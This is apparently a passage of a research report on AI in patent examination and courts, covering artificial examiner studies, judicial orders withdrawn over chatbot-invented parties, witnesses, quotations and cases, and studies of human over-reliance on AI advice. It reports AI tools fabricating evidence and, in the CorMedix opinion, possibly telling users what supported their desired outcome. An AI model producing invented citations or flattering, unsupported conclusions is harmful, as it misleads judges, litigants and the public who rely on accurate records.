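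Jang and colleagues conclude that lenient outcomes require several lenient settings at once, because adding up the separate effects predicts a rate of only about 55% for the most lenient profile. But they never tested low strictness alone. When strictness is below 0.4, the software also adds an instruction to give the applicant the benefit of the doubt, and that instruction may explain much of the gap between the predicted and observed rates.

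They also report that at least one artificial examiner agreed with the direction of the appeal board's decision in 99 of the 100 cases. As they acknowledge, this is weak evidence of accuracy, because one examiner that always rejected and another that never did would together have matched all 100.

The examiners' disagreement about obviousness reached 71% of its possible maximum, compared with 37% for description and clarity. The artificial examiners were poor at eligibility, raising it in only one of the 29 cases in which the board had considered it. An office that uses a model to draft rejections would have to decide how strict to make it, because a few words in the instructions can change the outcome of many applications.

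### What is known about the ASAP! results

There is little public evidence on the quality of the lists that ASAP! gave applicants. The best-known complaint is an anonymous reader comment under IPWatchdog's April 2026 article. The commenter claimed to be a patent attorney with one of the five petitions granted in a technology centre that covers mechanical fields, among others. They wrote that three of the ten documents were "at best tangentially relevant" and that the other seven "missed the mark by miles". The client had hoped to avoid one or two office actions by amending the claims early.

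A second anonymous commenter wrote that examiners had repeatedly told management that the AI search was ineffective. Nobody has publicly verified either account, and the first, even if accurate, describes only one application. IPWatchdog later quoted the comments in an article without adding evidence.

The USPTO said it would ask participants for feedback and study how the lists affected applicants' decisions and whether it could produce the lists on a larger scale. Its page on the closed programme gives no results. The office could compare each list with the documents that the examiner later cited and calculate recall and precision at 10. However, the examiner would have seen the list, so the citations would not be fully independent of it.

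Figures on use are easier to find. In September 2026 Debbie Stephens, the USPTO's chief information officer, said that one AI tool had summarised more than 100,000 applications for patent examiners (Will, 2026, *USPTO has over 20 AI capabilities with more coming, CIO says*). This suggests that examiners now receive machine-written text. Stephens said the office would make sure that AI was "sound before we release it" and was looking at "adoption metrics and usage all the time", but she gave no error rate with either remark.

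### Types of error, and how human examiners compare

**Missed art** is the most serious error, because the office may grant a patent that someone else then has to challenge. One cause is that the application and the earlier document use different words for the same thing. Another is that patents often describe something in full only once. After introducing "a heat-resistant composite material", the text may refer only to "the material", so a tool that compares short passages can miss that the material resists heat.

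Irrelevant prior art mostly wastes time. It can also do harm if a model treats a weak match as a reason to reject an application, as the models in PatRe often did.

A model can find the right prior art and still get the examination wrong by misreading the claim. Hu and colleagues found that six of seven models were better at listing the elements of a claim than at matching them to the evidence. For example, a model might correctly list "heated steering wheel" but match it to a passage about a heated seat. The gap between the two tasks was 17.0 points for GPT-5.6-Sol and 18.5 for Claude Opus 5, on a 100-point measure that combines precision and recall.

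A model can reach the correct overall verdict on novelty while misjudging an individual element of the claim. *Is It Novel and Why?* (Knappich, Hätty and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes testing novelty one element at a time. Its dataset has 3,658 first claims, with references to the passages that European examiners matched to each element.

Hindsight is harder to measure. The models in PatRe missed few obviousness objections but raised many that the examiner had not, which could result from hindsight or from a general tendency to reject. PatEx-Gym's date filter removes later documents from the search, but not what the model learned from later text during training. A model may even have seen the real office action, because US patent records are public.

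Human examiners vary too, granting patents at very different rates even within a technology area, where the USPTO assigns applications more or less at random. Jang and colleagues summarise earlier research on why, which found that more experienced examiners grant more often and cite less prior art, while more specialised ones grant less often. When examiners are promoted, they have less time per case and grant more patents, and the additional patents are below average in quality.

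These studies show that people are inconsistent, but they do not give a human recall figure to compare with Claude Opus 5's 48.7%. To measure one, a second examiner would have to search the same applications without seeing the first examiner's citations. The second examiner's recall would almost certainly be below 100%, because the two would stop at different points and find different documents. If all examiners relied on the same search tool, their results might become more consistent, but they would also tend to miss the same documents.

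## How have false statements from AI entered court orders?

In the best-documented cases, someone on a judge's staff used a chatbot for research or drafting, and the court issued the text before anyone had checked it properly. On 23 July 2025, two American federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, each withdrew such an order after lawyers for the losing side found errors. Wingate's replacement order still cited a case that does not exist, and in October 2026 an appeals court removed him from the case.

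### The restraining order in Mississippi

Mississippi's House Bill 1193 bars public schools and universities from requiring diversity training and from keeping offices or courses that promote a list of "divisive concepts". Schools that repeatedly break the law can lose state funding. A group of teachers, professors, students, parents and organisations sued in June 2025 (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*). The case, *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, went to Judge Henry Wingate, a federal judge since 1985.

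On 20 July the court issued a temporary restraining order, which blocks a law for a short time until the judge can hear fuller argument. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, lists the false statements that the appeal court later found in it:

- It named 11 people and organisations as plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case.
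- It listed two officials as defendants in roles in which nobody had sued them.
- It claimed that the law had already led three universities or colleges to cancel diversity programmes, without any evidence in the record.
- It attributed four phrases to the law that appear nowhere in it, including "critical race theory" and "institutional bias".
- It cited sworn statements from four people who do not appear in the record and may not exist.

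The wrong party names were embarrassing but probably changed nothing. The other errors concerned questions that Wingate had to decide. To get such an order, plaintiffs must show, among other things, that they will probably win the case and that without the order they would suffer harm that a court could not repair later. Sworn statements and cancelled programmes are evidence of harm, and a dispute about free speech depends on which words the law forbids.

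Three months later, Wingate (2025) explained what had happened in a letter to the federal courts' administrative office. A law clerk had used Perplexity, a tool that searches the web and has a language model write an answer from the results. The clerk wanted to "synthesize publicly available information on the docket" and did not enter anything sealed or confidential. Drafts in Wingate's chambers normally go through several levels of review, including cite-checking software, but this early draft reached the docket without that review.

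The clerk's prompts are not public, so nobody outside the chambers can say how the tool produced these details. But the errors look like guesses about a typical case of this kind. The extra plaintiffs included Mississippi Votes and the Mississippi Library Association, real organisations that might well have opposed the law. Two of the false quotations, "race or sex stereotyping" and "race or sex scapegoating", are defined terms in a 2020 presidential order on diversity training, and some states have copied that wording. Most federal court filings are in a paid database, so a web search may have found only news reports and scattered copies of the documents.

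### A replacement with the old date

The state's lawyers asked the court to clarify and correct the order on 22 July, and the plaintiffs did not object. The next day the court replaced the original on the docket with a corrected version dated 20 July.

Wingate says his staff kept the case history transparent. They entered a short order on 23 July granting the state's request and updated the original docket entry to record the replacement. The appeal court described the same events as an unexplained, backdated replacement. Both descriptions can be accurate. Readers of the docket could see that the order had changed, but not what had been wrong with it, because the original was gone.

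The state then asked the court to restore the original and mark it as superseded. On 1 August the court refused and called the errors "clerical". Wingate later said that by "clerical" he meant a failure to confirm certain information, as opposed to an error in the core legal reasoning. That is much broader than the usual meaning, which is a slip in copying, such as a wrong date. The errors included sworn statements attributed to four people who were not in the record, which a slip in copying could not explain.

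He removed the order because people might cite it, especially those without a lawyer. A notice of withdrawal on the original would also have dealt with that risk. The clerk's office has kept a copy, but the public can read the original only because the state had attached it to a later motion. Judge Jerry Smith, who wrote the appeal court's opinion, called the panel "lucky" that the state had done so.

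The corrected version still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a decision of the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeal court. No such case exists. The news site Mississippi Today questioned the citation that same month, according to Robinson, but the court did not correct it.

Wingate said that a single draft had skipped review, but that does not easily explain why the citation to *Cousins* remained in the replacement order. When his staff prepared the replacement, they knew that the original order contained false statements, and they could have looked up *Cousins* in a legal database in a minute. Perhaps they corrected only the items that the state had listed. Wingate's letter of October 2025 does not mention *Cousins*.

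The letter describes two new safeguards. A second law clerk must independently review every draft before it reaches Wingate, and staff must print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. The printing rule would have exposed *Cousins*, because staff would have found no such case on Westlaw. The second clerk also has to compare the draft with the docket, since printing the cases would not have exposed the false plaintiffs. The Federal Judicial Center's handbook for law clerks had recommended a check by a second clerk five years earlier.

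### The Fifth Circuit takes the case away

In August 2025 Wingate granted a preliminary injunction in *Jackson Federation of Teachers, et al. vs. Lynn Fitch, et al* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi. This longer-lasting order blocked parts of the law while the case continued. Wingate found that the law conflicted with the First Amendment and wrote that enforcing it would cause irreparable harm. The state appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi.

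The fabrications that Robinson and Arrington describe were all in the restraining order and its replacement, not in the injunction under appeal. At the hearing, one of the appeal judges still asked whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed Wingate's decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. That is hard to establish, because a judge who has read false evidence of harm in July may remember it in August, even if the later order does not cite it.

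On 22 October 2026 the panel vacated the injunction and told the district's chief judge to reassign the case. Smith called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least" and found that the court had misread Supreme Court precedent. He wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had ignored and manipulated the law, apparently for political reasons. Smith evidently could not tell whether the judge or the software had produced the legal reasoning. Judges also misread precedents without AI, and disagree about what they mean, so this part of the criticism is weaker evidence of an AI error than the missing *Cousins* case.

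All three judges agreed to vacate the injunction and reassign the case, but only one colleague joined the rest of Smith's opinion, including its harsh language. The third judge, Catharina Haynes, agreed only with the last paragraph, which sets out that outcome.

Appeal courts rarely replace a trial judge. The Fifth Circuit has two tests for doing so and found that this case met both. Under the first, the court weighs whether the judge could set aside earlier views, whether a change would protect the appearance of justice, and how much work the new judge would have to repeat. The second is whether an objective observer might reasonably doubt the judge's impartiality. Neither test depends on AI, so the panel could also have replaced the judge if a clerk had made up the parties without it.

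The panel imposed no sanctions and did not decide whether the law is constitutional, but it spent ten pages on how the next judge should interpret the law. A lawyer for the plaintiffs said in ABC News' *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal* (2026) that the blocked parts would take effect a week after the deadline for requesting a rehearing passed or the court refused one. The plaintiffs therefore stood to lose their protection partly because of errors from the judge's chambers, though they might have lost it anyway, given the panel's view of the legal reasoning.

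### The withdrawn opinion in New Jersey

Neals was handling a lawsuit by investors in CorMedix, a drug company. According to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*, the investors alleged that directors and officers misled the market while seeking approval for a treatment for catheter-related infections. The defendants asked Neals to dismiss the case, and on 30 June 2025 the court published an opinion denying their request.

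On 22 July a lawyer for the defendants wrote to the court about three kinds of error, which Grassley (2025) sets out in a letter to Neals:

- The opinion quoted two statements by the defendants that nobody alleged they had made. One had an executive announcing that the company had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing".
- It quoted passages from earlier court decisions that do not contain them.
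- It reported that judges in earlier cases had refused to dismiss when they had in fact dismissed.

The reversed outcomes all favoured the result the opinion reached. A list of similar lawsuits that other judges allowed to continue is persuasive to a judge deciding whether to let a lawsuit continue. Language models tend to give users the support they ask for, which might explain the pattern, but the prompts in this case are not public either.

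Neals (2025) said that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission or disclosure. This broke the law school's policy and the chambers' rule, which staff had received only orally. As in Mississippi, the court had then published an early draft by mistake, before the usual review.

"Legal research" could explain the false quotations from court decisions and the reversed outcomes, but it may not cover everything the intern did. The two statements by the company concern the facts of the case, which a person doing legal research would not normally need a chatbot for. The tool may also have summarised the complaint or written part of the draft. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* goes further than Neals did, describing both judges as admitting that their staff had used AI to draft the orders.

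Neals removed the opinion the day after the lawyer's letter and issued a new one on 19 August, again refusing to dismiss the case. This suggests the false material had not decided the outcome, but the evidence is weak because he was reviewing his own conclusion.

Grassley complained that the new opinion did not mention the withdrawn one, but Neals pointed to a footnote on page 10 that does. It states that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion" and withdrawn it. The footnote does not mention AI or false quotations, so a reader would learn only that the court had published a draft too early.

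### What the Senate inquiry found out

Chuck Grassley, the Iowa senator who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges on 6 October 2025. He asked Neals eight questions, including which tools the staff had used and how, what checks they had done, and what had caused each error. The judges gave him answers that the parties had not received. Grassley cites a Reuters story from 4 August, which ran under a headline saying that Wingate would not explain his ruling.

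In their answers, neither judge said who put the draft on the docket or how an order could be published without the judge's approval. Grassley had asked Neals to explain each misstatement separately, but Neals gave a single explanation for all of them.

The two letters are also not independent accounts. They are dated a day apart and share several almost identical sentences, including the description of the normal review process and the statement that the draft "should have never been docketed". Someone may have helped both judges with the wording, or one may have worked from the other's text. Their explanations could still be true, but nobody outside the chambers appears to have checked them. The Fifth Circuit also relied on Wingate's explanation of how the errors arose.

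In a Senate speech, published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Grassley credited the judges for responding but said it "ultimately doesn't matter" that an intern and a clerk had generated the errors. He argued that lawyers cannot excuse a faulty brief by blaming a junior colleague, so judges should not be able to either. His argument is sound about responsibility, but to prevent another error, a court also needs to know who did what and where a check failed.

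Wingate added checks but did not announce a ban on AI. Neals put in writing his ban on using generative AI for research and drafting. He distinguishes this from using ordinary research tools with built-in AI, which he considers unavoidable. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that Neals's response dismayed supporters of the technology. Some judges and law professors thought courts had more to gain from learning to use it.

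A ban on chatbots is a weak safeguard against this error. Neals and the intern's law school had both banned them, but the intern used one anyway. People who break a ban also have a reason to hide it, so the reviewer won't know that a draft needs extra care. Reviewers can catch the error by opening every cited case and searching for every quotation, whether or not the author admits to using a chatbot.

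### Cases in Brazil, India and Argentina

Judges and their staff have introduced similar errors elsewhere. In November 2023, Brazil's National Council of Justice began investigating a federal judge in the state of Acre whose ruling cited false precedents from ChatGPT and attributed them to the Superior Court of Justice. The judge called this a mere mistake by a staff member and blamed a heavy workload.

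In August 2025 a junior judge in Vijayawada, in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, cited four nonexistent judgments in a property dispute. The judge had used an AI tool for the first time and believed the citations were real. The state's High Court let the order stand because the legal principles in it were correct. When the dispute reached India's Supreme Court in February 2026, the judges said that basing a decision on fake judgments would be misconduct, not merely a mistake in deciding the case.

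In India, the High Court asked whether the outcome was right, while the Supreme Court was concerned with whether the public can trust how courts reach their decisions. The Fifth Circuit faced both questions in the Mississippi appeal. An order can reach a defensible result and still rest partly on reasons that nobody at the court verified.

In Argentina, an appeal court annulled a criminal judgment from the province of Chubut that still contained a chatbot's message to its user.

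### Types of error, and which check should catch them

The table lists each type of error with an ordinary check that should have caught it. The example of an omission comes from the Home Office's test of AI summaries of asylum interviews, because none of the court cases above involved an omission.

| Error | Example | Check that should catch it | Why it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | *Cousins*, in Wingate's replacement order | Looking up every citation | Unclear; staff may have corrected only the errors that the state had listed |
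| Invented facts about the case | Eleven extra plaintiffs and four witnesses in Mississippi | Comparing the draft with the docket and exhibits | The court published the draft before review |
| Invented quotation | Four phrases attributed to House Bill 1193; two statements attributed to CorMedix | Searching the original document for the quoted words | The courts published the drafts before review |
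| Real case misreported | Dismissed lawsuits that Neals's opinion described as going ahead | Reading the cited decision to the end | The court published the draft before review |
| Omission in a summary | Some of the 9% of Home Office summaries that were inaccurate or incomplete | Reading the summary against the full record | It did; specialists caught these |
| Leftover chatbot text | A message to the user in the Chubut judgment | Proofreading the final version | Apparently nobody read the final text closely |

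The judges attribute most of the failures in Mississippi and New Jersey to staff skipping existing checks. If so, these cases show how easily a draft can bypass review, but they are poor evidence of how well review works when it happens. *Cousins* is the exception, because Wingate's staff had good reason to check the replacement carefully.

The errors also differ in how much work they take to find. Cite-checking software can flag a nonexistent case in seconds. Wingate and Neals both say that their cite-checking tools use AI and that law clerks verify the results. A misreported case takes longer to catch, because someone has to read far enough to see who won. Cite-checking software also won't notice an extra plaintiff. An internet search would confirm that the Mississippi Library Association exists, and only the docket shows that it had not sued.

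Omissions are the hardest errors to find. A reader can look up a false quotation, but if a summary leaves out the one witness who supported the defendant, nothing on the page shows the gap. The losing party might notice that the judge never mentioned the witness. But judges often leave out evidence they consider unimportant, so the party could not tell whether the judge had rejected the testimony or never seen it.

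False statements can also enter court orders from outside the court. In the Georgia case *Shahid v. Esaam*, a trial judge signed an order that a lawyer had drafted and that relied on nonexistent cases. A second clerk who checked every citation would catch this just as well, no matter who wrote the draft.

### Why nobody knows how often this happens

These are only the errors that somebody noticed and made public. Two cases were admitted in one summer, but American federal courts could have issued many more faulty orders in that time.

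The way the known cases were found suggests that there are others. The lawyers who found the errors worked for a state government and a large law firm. They had time, database subscriptions and a strong motive to check, because their clients had just lost. A tenant who loses an eviction case without a lawyer has the motive but probably not the time or the subscriptions. When one side loses by default because it never appeared in court, there may be nobody to check the order. Even the CorMedix lawyers did not write to the court until three weeks after it had published the opinion, and *Cousins* stayed in the Mississippi order after a newspaper had questioned it.

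The mix of errors in the known cases is also probably unrepresentative. Invented cases and false quotations are easier to prove than slanted summaries, so public lists of AI errors will contain more of them even if slanted summaries are more common.

It is also hard to know which errors come from AI. Wingate's letter twice gives the wrong year in the case number, and one of Grassley's footnotes names Wingate instead of Neals as the judge in the CorMedix case. People made slips like these long before chatbots existed. Invented witnesses are much stronger evidence of AI use, but even in Mississippi the public couldn't be certain AI was involved until Wingate said so.

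The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) gave Grassley no count of AI errors in the courts' own orders, though it had sent interim guidance on AI to all federal courts eight days after the two withdrawals. It told him that it knew "anecdotally" of cases in which judges had acted over possible AI use in filings, but did not track them systematically at national level. Even less is known about mistakes that staff catch before an order goes out, such as the memo with ten fake cases that one judge described in the federal survey.

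## Do judges, clerks and examiners rely too much on the model?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives working judges, court staff or patent examiners wrong answers from a language model and counts how many they accept. The closest evidence comes from law students who reviewed debt cases from Los Angeles with an AI tool. They corrected most of the tool's mistakes but accepted some that students without the tool tended to avoid. The students using it had up to ten minutes for each case, whereas the court's own staff average four.

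### Measuring over-reliance

Counting how often people agree with a tool does not measure over-reliance. A law clerk who accepts 95 suggestions out of 100 is doing well if those 95 are right and the other five are wrong. Researchers need to know the correct answer to each question and what the user would have answered without help. They can then calculate two rates:

- **Adopting right advice.** When the user is wrong alone and the model is right, how often does the user switch to the right answer?
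- **Resisting wrong advice.** When the user is right alone and the model is wrong, how often does the user keep the right answer?

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 46 physicians who answered medical cases with and without a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model. They adopted right advice 64.3% of the time and resisted wrong advice 64.6% of the time, so they gave up a correct answer in about a third of the cases where the model could mislead them. The rise in average accuracy hides these errors.

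Another design compares two groups, one with the tool and one without. Nobody has to answer the same question twice, but researchers cannot tell which people changed their minds.

Researchers also define reliance differently. According to *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), some count how often people follow wrong suggestions, while others combine right and wrong suggestions in one ratio, so two studies that both report "40% reliance" may have measured different things.

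*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains in a short review of the research that automation bias produces two kinds of error. People follow bad advice, or they miss a problem that the tool did not flag. The American judge Scott Schlegel describes a near miss of the second kind in *The Tool Followed My Instructions*. He had given an AI tool a legal question, and an experienced law clerk noticed that the case was moot, meaning that a ruling would no longer make any difference. The tool had not raised this because he had not asked about it. An experiment that only plants wrong answers would not measure this kind of error.

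*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) says that a single bad decision rarely proves automation bias, because establishing a psychological bias usually takes several data points. The Wingate order, for example, contained false statements, but it doesn't show whether anyone read and trusted them.

The number of errors that reach a final decision depends on the reviewers as well as the model:

errors left after review = model's error rate × share of those errors that reviewers miss

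Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model makes a mistake in 10% of draft orders and reviewers miss 40% of those mistakes. Then 4% of the orders still contain a mistake (0.10 × 0.40). If a better model makes mistakes in only 5% of drafts, but reviewers have come to trust it and miss 80% of them, the share is still 4% (0.05 × 0.80). This calculation leaves out mistakes that reviewers introduce by changing something the model got right.

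### An audit of 188 default judgments

A court can grant a default judgment when the defendant never responds to the lawsuit. At the Los Angeles County Superior Court, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, so there is usually nobody on the other side to point out a defect, and the court's staff have to find it.

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted such a judgment. The plaintiffs were debt buyers, companies that purchase unpaid debts from lenders. California law requires them to prove, among other things, how much the defendant owed and who has owned the debt since. The audit found three levels of defect:

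- 4% of the cases had a major defect that should have prevented judgment, such as a lawsuit filed after the four-year time limit.
- 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount of the judgment.
- 32% had errors that the plaintiff should have had to correct first, such as failing to prove the debtor's last known address.

The court handles as many as 30,000 of these requests a year, so a 4% rate would mean up to 1,200 judgments it should not have granted. But 4% of 188 is only seven or eight cases, so this is a rough estimate.

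Three law students working as research assistants reviewed each case independently, using guidelines that lawyers and court staff had written, and the majority decided. Pairs of reviewers gave the same answer 92% of the time on the balance owed when the lender wrote off the debt, but most cases pass this test, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement, was 0.50, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Some of the "errors" in the audit and in the later experiment may therefore be reasonable differences of opinion.

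### How the Default Assistant works

The Stanford team built its Default Assistant with the court's judges and research attorneys. The tool checks seven legal requirements, most of which it divides into smaller questions. For each question it goes through the following steps:

1. **Finding pages.** The software has already converted the scanned file, about 55 pages on average, into text. It retrieves the four or ten pages most relevant to the question.
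2. **Picking quotes.** A language model, GPT-4.1, selects the sentences and tables needed to answer it.
3. **Checking the quotes.** Ordinary software looks for each quote in the original file, replaces it with an exact copy and throws away any quote that it cannot find.
4. **Writing the answer.** The model recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and explains why, citing the remaining quotes.

The reviewer sees the recommendation, the explanation and the quotes, and can open the original page with the passage highlighted.

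The third step should keep any invented quote from reaching the reviewer. The tool can still miss the page with a conflicting payment date or draw the wrong conclusion from a real sentence.

### The experiment with 66 law students

The researchers gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training, which they had designed with a research attorney from the court. They then randomly assigned the students to work with or without the tool, in separate rooms. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each.

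The analysis covers 204 case reviews in each group. In total, that is about half of the 792 reviews that 66 students with 12 cases each would produce, and Worledge and colleagues do not explain the difference.

Students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement, a relative gain of 6.0%, and took 25.9% less time. The table compares their accuracy with that of students working alone and that of the tool's recommendations.

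| Requirement | Students alone | Students with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Chain of ownership | 88% | 93% | 92% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| Request consistent with the complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% |

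The gains in accuracy were statistically significant for the first three requirements, which involve searching many pages for a particular fact. An improvement of 6 percentage points roughly halved the error rate, from about 12% to 6%.

### What the students did with wrong advice

Worledge and colleagues counted an error as over-reliance when a student with the tool accepted a wrong recommendation on a question that a student without it had answered correctly. They found a few such cases for each requirement. Students still corrected most of the tool's mistakes, and they gained more from following correct recommendations than they lost through over-reliance.

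The accuracy figures point to a second problem, which is trusting the tool too little. The tool was wrong in about 7% of the 1,428 decisions (204 reviews of seven requirements each), or roughly 100 times. Students using it made about 90 mistakes. If they corrected most of the tool's mistakes, no more than about 50 of their own came from following it, and at least 40 or so must have come from rejecting a correct recommendation. The students therefore lost nearly as much accuracy by trusting the tool too little as by trusting it too much, or perhaps more.

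Students with the tool did only about one percentage point better than the tool alone, a difference that was not statistically significant, because they corrected many errors but added almost as many. Their review could still be useful, since some errors matter much more than others, but a court cannot estimate the benefit of human review from the corrections alone.

The experiment can settle little about the most serious defects, because only 11 of the 204 reviews involved a defect that should have blocked the judgment. Students without the tool rejected eight of the 11, and students with it rejected nine. The difference was larger for inflated or otherwise inconsistent requests, where students caught 11 of 18 without the tool and 17 of 18 with it.

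Much of the overall gain came from fewer false alarms. Students accepted 82% of the cases without a minor error, up from 69%. This helps creditors with valid claims, but false alarms are not the main problem in Los Angeles. In the part of the audit sample drawn from requests for judgment, the court had rejected no cases on these grounds, although six had major defects. Court staff might therefore gain less than the students from avoiding false alarms, and more from catching defects.

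The researchers also tested whether the tool treats defendants differently depending on their names. In 155 cases, they replaced the defendant's name throughout the file with names that people associate with women or men and with Asian, Black, Hispanic or white Americans. The tool's average accuracy differed by less than 0.8 percentage points between any two groups. This is reassuring about names, but the researchers did not vary other details that can suggest someone's background, such as an address or a list of purchases. They also tested only the tool's recommendations, not what a reviewer does with them.

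The students may have been more careful than staff would be, because they worked from an explicit checklist, which the court does not normally use, and used the tool for only a few hours. Someone who has seen it give the right answer for months may stop opening the highlighted pages. The team is planning a year-long study at the court that could show whether this happens.

### Judges and risk scores

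Researchers have studied judges' reliance on an older kind of tool, the pretrial risk score. Some American courts give judges this score, which predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another offence if released before trial. Most of these scores come from simple statistical formulas based on facts such as age and criminal record.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews this research and finds no sign of over-reliance. In the first randomised field trial, judges followed the tool's recommendation 70% of the time, but their decisions were wrong about as often as in the comparison group, where judges did not see the score. Judges would therefore probably have made many of the same decisions without the tool. A study of a sentencing tool in Virginia found that the tool's influence declined over time, whereas we would expect it to grow if judges had become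 complacent.

Another study, of 62 judges, found that some made better decisions when they overruled the algorithm's recommendations, while others made worse ones. The judges who improved on the algorithm were less likely to release people in violent or aggravated cases. Those who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, even though the address does little to predict whether someone will misbehave.

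Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think these results should ease fears of automation bias in the courts. That seems fair for risk scores, though nearly all the evidence is American. The results are weaker evidence about language models, because agreeing with a machine-written draft saves a judge far more work than agreeing with a risk score. Judges have to write the reasons for a decision whether or not they follow a score, but if they disagree with a draft they have to write a new one.

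The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan did not test whether judges rely too much on the model. The training steered judges away from questions whose answers are hard to verify, but Mehmood and colleagues do not report how judges responded to wrong answers.

### Patent examiners

No published experiment appears to test whether patent examiners accept wrong suggestions from a language model. The closest is an experiment on patent searching by Choudhury, Starr and Agarwal, described in Route Fifty's *Algorithms can be gamed, but experienced humans can help* (2020). The researchers warned that a machine-learning search tool may give users without expertise in the field biased results when an application leaves out information, possibly on purpose. An applicant could mislead the tool by avoiding the usual terms for an invention. The experiment predates ChatGPT and concerned search rather than written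 analysis.

According to National Law Review, Jamie Holcombe, then the USPTO's chief information officer, said that 30% of references came from Similarity Search, an AI search tool. At the time, only some technology groups had to use it. The figure suggests that examiners found the tool useful, but it doesn't show whether they overlooked better documents. Some examiners doubted the quality of the results, which is a reason to expect under-reliance as well.

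When the USPTO introduced the tool in 2022, it stressed that examiners had "freedom of discretion" over whether to apply the results. Examiners therefore don't have to use a bad result. The greater danger with a search tool is that an examiner reads a plausible list of documents and stops looking. To measure this, the office could remove the most important document from the list for some old applications and count how many examiners still find it.

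### Evidence from other professions

Everything in this part is indirect evidence, because the people in these studies were not doing the work of a court or patent office.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of automation bias in several settings, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. In one randomised experiment, 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. The effect of effort matters most for drafting, because correcting a sentence takes longer than leaving it alone.

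Professionals may show less automation bias than such volunteers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the answer and earned more by finishing quickly. All four studies without automation bias tested experts on tasks that matched their jobs. Where experts doing realistic work did show the bias, it was much weaker. This is encouraging for judges and examiners, but those with many cases to close also have a reason to finish quickly.

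The physicians' results suggest that expertise may not be enough to prevent overreliance, particularly when an answer comes with a citation. Physicians adopted right advice 77% of the time when it had a supporting citation, compared with 34% when it did not. But they resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time when it had a citation, compared with 92% when it did not. The wrong answers with citations may also have been more plausible in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole difference. Still, the difference is large enough to cast doubt on citations as a safeguard.

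The Default Assistant also relies on citations, and the students who used it caught most of its errors. *Trusting the Tool* suggests a way to reconcile the two results. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A reviewer can check a payment date in a 55-page file by opening the highlighted page and reading one line. A citation to a 40-page judgment helps less if the reviewer has to read most of it to learn whether it supports the argument. Similarly, a patent examiner can check a matched passage more easily than a reason for combining two documents.

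Experts can find a model's errors when they expect them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), language models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The judges who marked the written decisions found missing reasoning, incorrect judicial panels and a citation to a legal provision that does not exist. They remarked that one text "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". But examiners have good reason to read carefully, so the exam does not show how many of these errors a judge would notice after reviewing many drafts in a day.

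Deciding before looking at the model's answer reduces over-reliance, according to the same review in *Trusting the Tool*. Some judges already work this way, including Sir Colin Birss, who asks Copilot for comments only after he has written his judgment. But this gives up most of the time savings, because a reviewer who has already found the payment date no longer needs the Default Assistant to find it.

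The evidence that AI weakens legal skills over time is mixed so far. The University of Minnesota Law School describes an experiment with about 100 law students. Those who used AI early did better later, even after the researchers took it away, according to *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, the American Arbitration Association's interview with one of the researchers. He also discussed the risks of using AI to revise finished work. The experiment covered a single series of tasks, so it cannot show how several years of using AI would affect a clerk.

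### How much time there is to check

Los Angeles research attorneys have about four minutes to check more than a dozen requirements in each debt case. For a file of 55 pages, that is less than five seconds per page. The research assistants who did the audit took 14.1 minutes on average. The court therefore missed defects at least partly because of time pressure.

The tool would not remove this pressure. In the experiment, it cut the average time per requirement from about 49 seconds to 37, or from roughly 5.8 minutes to 4.3 for seven requirements. That is still slightly longer than the court's average. Staff would have to work faster than the students did, and the easiest step to skip would be checking the model.

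More staff time would also help, and it might cost less than expected. Reviewing 30,000 cases at four minutes each takes 2,000 hours a year, about the working time of one full-time attorney. At ten minutes each, it would take 5,000 hours, or two and a half attorneys. Worledge and colleagues agree that more reviewers would help, but they point out that the number of collection cases is rising, and they expect debt buyers to file more lawsuits with the help of AI. A court could do both by introducing the tool and using the time it saves for more careful review.

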